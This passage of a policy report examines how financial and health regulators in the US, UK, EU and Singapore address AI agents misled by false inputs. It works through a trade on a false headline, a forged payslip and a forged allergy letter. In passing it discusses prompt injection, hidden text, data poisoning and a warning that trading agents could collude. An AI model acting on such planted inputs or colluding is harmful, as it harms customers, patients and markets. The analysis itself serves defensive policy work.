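House Democrats raised this problem in June 2026, when Foster and Sherman (2026) and several colleagues sent the SEC 13 questions and asked for answers by 31 July. They asked whether a customer's use of an outside agent changes the broker's duties, whether the SEC had required order-size limits or trade approvals, and when an AI developer would have to register as a broker or adviser. The question that directly covers the test case is whether the SEC has assessed the risk that agents will act on manipulated information, prompt injection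 or social-media rumours.

They also asked whether the SEC's present powers are sufficient, and urged it to revisit the issues in its 2023 proposal on brokers' use of predictive software, which the SEC withdrew in 2025. *Why Is the SEC So Silent About Agentic Trading* (elmerdata.ai, 2026), a personal blog post, reported finding no public reply by 13 August. That is weak evidence about what the SEC has done since then or in private.

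### New model guidance that leaves agents out

For 15 years, US bank supervisors assessed models against guidance known as SR 11-7. On 17 April, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced both SR 11-7 and a 2021 statement on models that banks use against money laundering. Two other bank regulators, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), issued the same guidance.

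A footnote in the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* excludes generative and agentic AI from its scope because they are new and changing quickly. The guidance leaves banks to choose controls for these systems under their general risk management. Even for the models it covers, it sets no enforceable standards. Supervisors won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it, but they can still act against unsafe practices or breaches of law.

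In the loan example, the guidance covers a statistical model that estimates the applicant's chance of default, but not the agent that reads the payslip or the simple program that compares repayments with 35% of income. A bank could therefore follow the guidance closely and validate only the statistical model, which worked correctly on a false income. However, the guidance names the quality of a model's inputs as a source of risk, so a thorough validator might still trace the income back to the agent.

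The OCC partly filled the gap on 4 November 2026 with a framework for its examiners. The framework calls the technology "super intelligence", the federal government's current term for AI in general. According to Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026), it gives real-time credit decisions as an example of the highest of four risk tiers and AI-assisted underwriting as an example of the second. The payslip agent would therefore probably rank higher if it approved loans itself than if it advised a loan officer. Technical sophistication matters less than what an agent can do, since a simple agent that can start payments may be more dangerous than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents.

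Several of the suggested controls address corrupted inputs. *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026), an account by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, lists prompt injection among the risks, and narrow permissions, rate limits and kill switches among the controls. The framework also covers approvals that come too fast for real review, the problem facing the reviewer with 100 drafts a day. National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* adds that banks should consider keeping records detailed enough to reconstruct an agent's important actions and having procedures for reversing harmful ones.

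Defences against prompt injection would miss a forged payslip. Testing with deceptive inputs has a better chance of exposing the weakness before the bank lends money, and good records would help it find other loans based on the same forgery. The payslip agent would keep running normally while it took harmful actions, a possibility the framework also recognises, according to National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks’ Use of “Super Intelligence”*.

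The OCC's framework does not bind banks. Mayer Brown's *The OCC’s Supervisory Framework For “Super Intelligence”* (2026) notes that the OCC mostly describes what a bank "may" or "could" do. The OCC doesn't expect banks to assess themselves against the framework, and it supervises only some US banks.

Examiners can still press banks by asking questions. In June, CNA's *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* reported that examiners were asking banks about kill switches and the use of AI in lending and sanctions checks. Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026) reported that by October all three agencies wanted to know how banks limit agents' authority, audit their decisions and shut them down. Both reports rely on unnamed sources.

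Older lending laws apply whatever technology the bank uses. A US lender that refuses an application must give specific reasons, which gives an honest applicant a chance to notice that the agent misread their income. This doesn't help catch a forged payslip that leads to an approval, because the applicant has no reason to complain. For most home loans, the lender must also verify income with reasonably reliable third-party records. But a payslip can count as such a record, so the agent could accept a good forgery and the lender would still appear to have followed the rule.

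Sanctions law is stricter, because a US bank can face a civil penalty for a prohibited payment even if it didn't know the payment was prohibited. The bank could therefore still be penalised if a planted article had fooled its compliance agent into approving the payment.

### Trading algorithms in the UK and EU

The UK and the EU share most of their rules on algorithmic trading because the UK kept the EU's rules when it left. Their definition of algorithmic trading covers a computer program that decides whether, when, at what price or in what quantity to trade, with little or no human involvement. A language-model agent that trades for an investment firm easily fits this definition, but it may not if a person reviews and approves every order.

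Firms must set maximum order values and volumes, reject orders priced too far from the market, and monitor trading in real time, with alerts within five seconds of a problem. After a set number of automatic trades by the same strategy, the system must switch itself off until a member of staff restarts it. This limit could stop an agent that kept buying on the same false story, but not the first $6,000 order. Firms must also have a kill function, but it would come too late for that order because it cancels only unfilled orders.

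Only investment firms have these duties, so a retail customer whose own agent trades through an app doesn't have to test the agent or build a kill function. The broker's controls still apply to the orders it receives.

The UK also makes named senior managers answerable for their part of the business. On 24 November 2026 the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) published guidance on how this applies to agents. Infosecurity Magazine's *Address AI Agent Risks or Face Action, FCA Warns Financial Firms* reports that managers must take "reasonable steps" to understand the risks, and that firms must show they can control their agents in real time and under stress. They remain responsible even when a supplier provides the agent. Penalties for breaking existing rules include fines and bans on individuals.

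This would not stop the $6,000 order, and a manager who had taken reasonable steps might not be at fault if a clever hoax succeeded. But it gives the manager a personal reason to find out which sources an agent may act on. Managers whose firms relied mainly on a supplier's assurances, as most firms in the Bank of England and FCA survey did, may find it hard to show that they understood the risks.

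### DORA and the EU AI Act

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since January 2025. It requires banks, investment firms and exchanges to manage their technology risks, test their systems, oversee suppliers and report major incidents. An event counts as an incident only if it compromises the security of the firm's network or information systems. Tampering with the firm's record of its holdings, as Yan and colleagues did in their tests, would qualify. If an intact news feed delivered a false headline exactly as published, the firm could lose money on it but probably wouldn't have to report it.

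The EU AI Act covers all sectors and sorts uses of AI by risk. It bans a few practices, such as certain kinds of social scoring, and requires that people be told when they are dealing with some AI systems. Developers of general-purpose models have separate duties. The most detailed rules are for two groups of *high-risk* systems, those with a listed sensitive use and those in products that already need safety approval, including many medical devices. An amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for products.

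The Act's high-risk list includes assessing an individual's creditworthiness, but not trading or lending to companies, and the Act exempts systems that detect financial fraud. The high-risk duties therefore do not apply to the agent behind the $6,000 order, even after 2027, but many will apply to an agent that assesses personal loans.

From December 2027, the developer of such a lending system must make it resistant to outsiders who try to change its output by exploiting its weaknesses. Where appropriate, the protection must cover poisoned training data and inputs designed to cause mistakes. Hidden text in a payslip would fall under this duty. It is less clear whether an ordinary forgery would, since a payslip good enough to fool a loan officer doesn't exploit a weakness specific to AI.

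The lender using the system must ensure that the input data it controls is relevant and sufficiently representative, but a forged payslip can meet both requirements. The lender must also keep logs and assign oversight to a competent person who can override or stop the system. Under the Act, this person must be able to watch for automation bias, but the trials described earlier suggest that knowing about the bias offers limited protection.

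An older kind of rule comes closer to requiring a provenance check. The EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive, which applies from 20 November 2026, requires lenders to base their assessments on accurate information about income and expenses and to verify it, where necessary against documents that can be independently checked. A lender that accepted a payslip without any verification would have a legal problem under the directive, whether a person or an agent had read it. Borrowers assessed by automated processing can also ask for a person to review the decision.

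### Singapore's proposed guidelines

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) proposed guidelines on AI risk in November 2025 that explicitly cover generative AI and agents, unlike the American model guidance. Financial firms would list their uses of AI and rate each one by its impact, complexity and how heavily the firm relies on it. Uses with higher ratings would need stronger controls on data, testing, human oversight and monitoring. Firms would have 12 months to adapt after MAS issued the final version.

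A careful firm following these MAS guidelines might test its trading agent with false headlines and find the weakness before a customer does. But the guidelines don't require a second source before a trade. They are also not law, so departing from them is not in itself an offence, although it can lower the regulator's opinion of the firm.

### The $6,000 order under each rule

| Rule | Stops the order? | What it might limit or reveal |
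|---|---|---|
| US Market Access Rule | No | Blocks further orders beyond the set credit or capital limit |
| FINRA supervision | No | Stored prompts could reveal the headline, if the broker runs the agent and keeps them |
| UK and EU algorithmic-trading rules | No | Limit repeated trades by an investment firm's agent |
| UK senior-manager duties | No | Make a named person answer for the firm's controls |
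| DORA | No | Reporting would cover a tampered data system, but probably not a false headline |
| EU AI Act | No | Trading is not on the high-risk list |
| Singapore's proposed guidelines | No | Testing could expose the weakness in advance |

No rule in the table stops the order, because none requires anyone to check whether the contract exists. Spreading false information, such as an invented contract, to move a share price is illegal in all these places, and US authorities prosecuted the Emulex hoaxer. But prosecution depends on finding the attacker, and the customer may never learn that there was one.

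### Are the existing rules enough?

Most regulators describe their approach as technology-neutral, meaning a firm's duties stay the same whatever tool it uses. IT Brew's *How FINRA is using AI* quotes FINRA's chief information officer, Steve Randich, as saying in October that firms' supervisory obligations "don't change because of AI". The OCC tells its examiners not to treat AI as a separate category of risk.

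This approach is sensible because a firm can't escape its duties by replacing an employee with an agent, and the regulator doesn't have to rewrite the rules for every new model. Some of the problems, such as false headlines, are also older than AI agents. Technical rules can become outdated. For example, a rule written in 2024 around filters for injected commands would have done little against false evidence.

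Regulators also worry about discouraging useful experiments. FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow* reports that the FDIC has asked how its examiners can distinguish unsafe adoption from controlled testing. But neutral rules need examiners who can enforce them, and the same article describes a letter from Senator Elizabeth Warren, who wants the bank regulators to reverse policy changes that she says weaken examiners' powers.

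FINRA's *Emerging Trend in GenAI* acknowledges that agents may lack the transparency and predictability that ordinary supervision relies on. A supervisor can ask an employee why she bought the shares and expect roughly the same answer the next day, but an agent's stated reason may only summarize the false report, and a second run may produce a different decision.

Officials at the Bank of England are more concerned about many agents acting together. At a central bankers' forum in Sintra in June, Sarah Breeden warned that agents trained in similar ways on similar data could all respond to a shock at once (Constantin, 2026, *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns*). She thought this might call for new rules. Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, said in November that trading agents could collude and threaten the supply of willing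 buyers and sellers (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). The committee's own November warning, mentioned earlier, was about how fast agents could move money.

Rules that apply to one firm at a time do not address this danger well. Suppose 400 customers, spread evenly over ten brokers, each have an agent that sells 300 shares after the same false headline. Each broker receives 40 ordinary orders for a total of 12,000 shares, and every order passes the checks required by the Market Access Rule. The market receives orders for 120,000 shares within minutes. In the simulation by Wang and Saxena, selling on that scale caused a crash without triggering the exchange's trading pause for an individual stock.

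The US already halts trading across the market when the S&P 500 falls 7% below its previous close, with further thresholds at 13% and 20%. But the false AP post moved the index by only about 1%, and a hoax about one company would normally move it far less. A halt meant for agents would have to be triggered by the speed of selling in one share, or stop only the agents from trading.

Neither kind of halt would help the customer who bought $6,000 of shares because of an invented contract, since one small order barely moves the price. A rule requiring a second source might help, but it would also delay trades on true news. Halts in share trading also wouldn't stop agents from moving bank deposits, and Senator Ruben Gallego has warned that such agents could set off a run on banks.

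Little money is at stake so far, which is the argument for waiting. In October, agent accounts held less than 0.1% of the assets on Robinhood's platform. Regulators still need to know when that changes, and order records don't necessarily show it. In the EU, firms' transaction reports identify the algorithm that made a decision within the firm, but not an outside agent that a customer has connected. The reports also aren't due until the end of the next working day.

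Regulators could start by requiring brokers to mark agents' orders when sending them to the market. This would show how much of the selling in a sudden fall came from agents, and would let a future halt apply only to agents. Brokers that keep agents in separate accounts, as Robinhood does, already know which orders to mark.

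## What do health regulators require?

Health regulators mostly make rules for products, and many AI tools that recommend drugs fall outside those rules. In the US, regulation depends mainly on whether the software is a *medical device*. If it is, its maker must meet requirements for testing, security and incident reporting. Otherwise, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates drugs and devices, has little authority over it.

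Suppose a patient has an infection that penicillin would treat best. A forged letter, supposedly from another hospital, states that the patient once had a severe reaction to penicillin. The hospital's AI tool reads the letter and recommends a less effective antibiotic, and a doctor signs the prescription.

### When decision support is a device

Since 2016, US law has excluded decision-support software from the definition of a device if it meets four conditions, which FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains:

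1. It doesn't process medical images, signals from laboratory instruments, or patterns such as a heart trace.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record or a treatment guideline.
3. It supports a health professional's decision and doesn't replace or direct that person's judgement.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

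The tool in the example could meet all four. It reads text, advises a doctor, and can show the letter and the guideline it used.

The FDA relaxed its approach to the third condition in January 2026. According to the law firm Hooper Lundy, software previously had to offer a list of treatments to stay outside device law. The FDA now won't enforce device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. One of the FDA's examples, transcribed in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), is software that recommends a specific antibiotic based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics.

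This change could make the forged letter harder to catch. A single recommendation leaves penicillin off the screen, whereas a list might still show it with an allergy warning, which could prompt the doctor to ask the patient about the reaction.

| Product | Device in the US? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Suggests antibiotics to a doctor from written records | Often no | It can meet all four conditions |
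| Looks for abnormalities in a scan | Yes | It processes an image |
| Sounds an alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection | Yes | The decision is urgent and the output is specific |
| Recommends treatment directly to patients | Yes, but the FDA doesn't enforce its rules for some low-risk products | The user isn't a health professional |
| Prescribes without a clinician | Probably | It replaces a professional's judgement |

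None of the four conditions depends on how easily an outsider could alter what the software reads. Device law can exempt a tool that reads letters from anywhere, but not one that reads only the hospital's own scans.

The four conditions are law, but the FDA's interpretation of them isn't binding. After public notice and comment, the health secretary can bring a type of software back under device law if it is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences.

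### What the doctor can review

For software to meet the fourth condition, the FDA recommends that it identify its inputs, describe how its developer built and tested it, and show the relevant facts about the patient. The FDA also recommends that the software flag "missing, corrupted, or unexpected" inputs.

In the example, the tool would show the allergy, the letter that reports it and a guideline against giving penicillin to allergic patients. A doctor who checked each step would find nothing wrong, because the recommendation follows from the letter. The tool could flag an impossible potassium level as corrupted, but nothing in the forged letter looks unusual.

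Independent review is more useful when something in the record contradicts the false note. For example, the patient may have safely taken amoxicillin, a closely related drug, after the date of the supposed reaction. A doctor who saw both entries would have good reason to question the letter. The FDA recommends that the inputs behind a recommendation not omit material information, which supports showing both. But a tool that has already classified the letter as reliable may not rank the amoxicillin entry high enough to display.

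The guidance is stricter about general medical knowledge than about patients' notes. Under it, sources such as guidelines should be independently verified as accurate and reliable. In one of its examples, software that drafts radiology reports remains a device if nobody can verify that its information comes from accepted sources. This resembles a provenance check, but it applies to the sources a product is designed to use, not to each document it processes. A tool built on a trusted library probably wouldn't become a device because someone slipped one false guideline into the library.

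The FDA recognises automation bias. It treats software for urgent decisions as failing the fourth condition, because the doctor is unlikely to have time to review the advice. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the FDA still hasn't explained when a decision counts as time-critical. In its examples, the FDA assumes that the doctor has enough time and training to understand the evidence. A doctor with 100 routine drafts to approve in a day may not have enough time, even if none of them is urgent.

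### What a device maker has to do

If the antibiotic tool issued prescriptions itself, it would probably be a device, and its maker would have several further duties.

Since 2023, makers of internet-connected medical devices have had to give the FDA a plan for finding and fixing security weaknesses and a list of each device's software components. They also need processes that give reasonable assurance that the device is secure. The FDA recommends a threat model, and a careful maker could include forged letters in it and test for them, but others might treat letters as ordinary clinical data and concentrate on protecting their networks.

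The US health-privacy law HIPAA also requires hospitals to protect electronic records from improper alteration. If an intruder edited the patient's allergy list, that protection would have failed. A letter that was false when it arrived probably wouldn't count as a failure, because nobody altered it in the hospital's system.

A significant change to a device normally requires another FDA review. Makers can avoid this with a *predetermined change control plan*, in which the FDA approves specific changes and the tests each must pass in advance. If those tests contain only genuine records, an update could pass them and still be easier to mislead than the version it replaced, as Gemini 3.1 Pro's results on MedMisBench suggest. A maker that rents its language model from another company may have little control over when the model changes.

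Manufacturers must report a death or serious injury to the FDA within 30 days of learning that their device may have caused or contributed to it. Hospitals must report deaths to the FDA and the manufacturer, and serious injuries to the manufacturer, within ten working days. But an infection that gets worse on a weaker antibiotic looks like ordinary treatment failure, so people may not suspect the tool. If the tool isn't a device, these reporting rules don't apply, and the FDA may never hear about the case.

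### The FDA's questions about generative AI

The FDA has not yet issued rules specific to generative or agentic devices. Its discussion paper *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, published on 18 August 2026, proposes no policy changes and leaves open whether the FDA would need new legal powers. MedTech Dive reported that no device then on the market used generative AI in a regulated way.

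*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) describes how the paper ranks risk on two scales. The first covers what a tool does, from giving information to directing an action, acting under supervision, and acting alone. The second covers the consequences of a wrong output, from limited to severe. On these scales, the antibiotic tool directs an action, and a mistake could be serious. Neither scale measures how easily someone could plant false text in a tool's inputs, so a tool that reads only the hospital's laboratory results could get the same rating as one that reads outside letters.

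The FDA is also considering whether to assess these products in roughly the way medical schools and licensing boards assess doctors. A device would first undergo standard tests of knowledge and safety, and its maker would then confirm its performance in realistic conditions. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) lists several ways to do this, including *shadow deployment*, or running the device on real cases without letting it affect care.

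An exam made up of genuine records would miss the weakness in the example, just as standard medical tests missed the poisoning in Alber and colleagues' models. Shadow deployment would use more realistic records, but a few months of real cases might not include any forged letters, so the maker would have to add some.

Another proposal would let makers sell a device with more uncertainty about its performance if they monitored it more closely afterwards. Lenz, who works on device regulation at a law firm, is doubtful because, in her firm's experience, the FDA has been reluctant to allow this. She also criticises the paper for not explaining how makers should set acceptance criteria for a device whose answers vary. Monitoring could also miss errors, because clinicians who review a sample of outputs may read the same false letter the tool was given and approve its advice.

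Some of the paper's 26 questions cover agentic systems and *device master files*, which would let a language model's supplier give the FDA confidential information without showing it to the device maker. Comments closed on 19 October, and Reuter (2026) reports in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* that the FDA received hundreds.

### States that let software renew prescriptions

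States license doctors and decide who may prescribe, so they can allow or forbid some uses of AI before the FDA acts. In January 2026 Utah announced a pilot in which software from the telehealth company Doctronic renews prescriptions for about 190 common drugs. Under the plan, doctors would review the first 250 renewals in each drug class before the software could act alone. The pilot excluded some riskier drugs, such as controlled painkillers.

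Limiting the software to renewals is a useful safeguard because a doctor has already chosen the drug and dose. It works best if ordinary software takes both from the pharmacy's records, so that nothing a patient types can change them. The review of 250 renewals offers weaker protection. Even if it found no mistakes, the failure rate could still be 1.2%, by the calculation used earlier for lending tests. Most of the renewals would also come from honest patients, so the review would provide little evidence about attacks.

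Other states have instead restricted AI in health care. In 2025, Illinois banned AI from making independent therapeutic decisions in mental health care. Texas requires clinicians who use AI for diagnosis to review the records it creates, but the forged letter in the example would not be one of those records, because it would have come from a person outside the hospital.

### The EU and the UK

The EU has no equivalent of the American exclusion for software whose advice a doctor can review. Under its Medical Device Regulation, software that provides information for treatment decisions is generally at least a class IIa device, and higher if a wrong decision could cause serious harm. An independent body has to assess it before sale, so the antibiotic tool would need an outside assessment in the EU even if it needed none in the US. Makers must also follow current good practice on information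 security and report most serious incidents within 15 days.

That outside assessment also makes an AI device high-risk under the AI Act. From 2 August 2028, its maker will also have to meet the Act's duties, including protection against manipulated inputs. The independent body will check compliance with both sets of rules in one assessment. Products already on sale by then will be exempt unless their design changes significantly, so a hospital could keep using an older system for years. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed reducing the overlap by removing medical devices from the products to which the high-risk duties apply directly.

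The UK regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), bases its approach on what a developer intends a product to do. It has said that a general-purpose language model is unlikely to be a medical device, but one that a developer adapts or markets for a medical purpose probably is. Under Great Britain's older rules, much decision-support software falls into the lowest-risk class, where the maker declares its own compliance. The MHRA has planned to move more of it into higher classes. It has also tested AI products in a trial programme called the AI Airlock, and in September 2025 it launched a national commission to advise on new rules.

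The National Health Service (NHS) in England has two clinical-safety standards that apply to health software whether or not it is a medical device. DCB0129 covers the maker and DCB0160 covers the organisation that uses the software. Both standards require a clinician as safety officer, a log of possible hazards and a written safety case. An NHS hospital installing the antibiotic tool would therefore have to consider how the tool could harm patients in that hospital.

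These standards come closer than device law to addressing the problem in the example, because a safety officer could list false letters as a hazard and require staff to confirm any new allergy that changes a treatment. But the standards don't name this hazard, so it is covered only if someone thinks to list it.

### Who answers for the wrong antibiotic?

The forger is to blame, but the patient may never find out who forged the letter. A US malpractice claim would probably start with the doctor, who signed the prescription. The court would ask whether a reasonable doctor would have trusted the letter or checked with the patient.

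The American rule on which software counts as a medical device can weaken the doctor's legal position. A vendor keeps its tool outside device law by giving the doctor enough information to review the tool's advice. If the advice is wrong, the patient's lawyer can then ask why the doctor didn't catch the mistake.

The American Medical Association (AMA), which represents US doctors, wants doctors, developers and health care organisations to share responsibility for clinical AI. *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that the AMA's November brief gives each group distinct duties. The AMA argues that doctors shouldn't have to be the safeguard against patient harm from AI when they have little control over how others build and install it. The AMA has an obvious interest here, and in its comments on the White House's AI plan it also asked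 for limits on doctors' liability for AI errors.

In Law360, Jesse Ehrenfeld of the American Medical Association objected to principles from the Federation of State Medical Boards that he said would make the doctor solely liable. Glenn Cohen, a health-law professor at Harvard, was surprised by the emphasis on doctors and suggested that hospitals should bear some liability if they buy or install AI poorly.

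*American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework* (Kallur) describes a framework for agentic AI that the AMA published in October. It assigns accountability according to each party's authority, control, knowledge of the risks and ability to prevent harm. In the antibiotic case, the doctor had authority over the prescription and could have asked the patient about the allergy. The hospital chose to let the tool read outside letters. The vendor was best placed to know how often a false note changes the tool's recommendation. By these criteria all three bear some responsibility, but the framework doesn't determine their shares, and it doesn't bind courts or health care providers.

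Suing the vendor may be easier in the EU than in the US, where courts haven't settled whether software counts as a product under liability law. The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers software placed on the market after 8 December 2026. A patient will have to show that the tool was defective and caused the harm, but not that the vendor was careless. Weak security can count as a defect, and the vendor's liability to the patient isn't reduced if someone else, such as a forger, contributed to the harm. The patient's main difficulty would be showing that a tool was defective because it accepted a convincing forged letter.

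### Which insurance policy pays?

Insurers began to exclude generative AI from some policies in 2026. National Law Review reports that in January the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording, published optional exclusions for general liability insurance, including one for bodily injury arising from generative AI. That exclusion would make little difference to the antibiotic claim, because general liability policies already exclude professional services.

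A doctor's professional liability insurance matters more. Hamilton Select, a US insurer, excludes claims "in any way involving" the insured's use of generative AI. That exclusion could apply to the antibiotic case even though a person forged the letter and a doctor made the final decision. According to National Law Review, a policy without such an exclusion would probably pay when a doctor reads an AI-generated note and misses a mistake, but coverage is less certain when the mistake leads to a prescription without any human error.

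Other policies are less likely to help. Cyber insurance mainly covers data breaches and failures of network security, and a forged letter that arrives through the normal channel may be neither. The vendor's insurance might pay, but the vendor's contract with the hospital may cap what the hospital can recover.

An insurer might also try to cancel a policy if the hospital described its use of AI inaccurately when applying. Some hospitals would struggle to describe it accurately, since most leaders in the Imprivata survey said staff were deploying AI without formal approval. If an exclusion is so broad that it also covers predictive text and long-established clinical software, a court may find it ambiguous and interpret it in the hospital's favour.

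### Lighter rules or stricter ones?

The argument for lighter rules is that patients also suffer when useful software arrives late. Suppose an antibiotic tool would prevent 50 harmful prescriptions a year across a group of hospitals, but would cause five a year because of false notes. Delaying it by a year for an FDA review would mean 45 more harmful prescriptions. If the review led to changes that cut the five to one a year, it would take more than 11 years to make up for the delay.

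The U.S. Chamber of Commerce makes a version of this argument in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026). It supports ranking products by risk but warns that badly calibrated rules could delay patients' access and discourage investment. A draft bill from Senator Bill Cassidy, a Republican and physician, would let the FDA review software changes on a rolling basis and divide oversight of AI products between the FDA and the federal health-IT office, according to ExecutiveGov's *Senate Draft Bill Seeks Inputs on Healthcare AI Oversight* (2026). Faster reviews could also improve security by letting makers fix weaknesses sooner.

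The figures in the example are invented, and nobody has good real data. If the tool isn't a device, its maker has no duty to report harm to the FDA, so regulators might not notice if there were 50 harmful prescriptions instead of five. An attacker who found a note that worked could also use it on many patients. The case for lighter rules therefore depends on a harm rate that nobody would have to measure under those rules.

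McDermott Will & Schulte's *FDA loosens the reins* (2026) points out that the January guidance allows more products to reach the market without FDA review. Stricter rules could reverse that, but a longer review that used only genuine records wouldn't necessarily catch the problem. Two narrower requirements might do more with less burden. Regulators could require makers of tools outside device law to report serious harm, as device makers already must. They could also require these tools to show the doctor when a recommendation depends on a single outside document that nobody has confirmed. In the example, the doctor would then see that the only evidence of the allergy was one letter from another hospital, and could ask the patient before signing.
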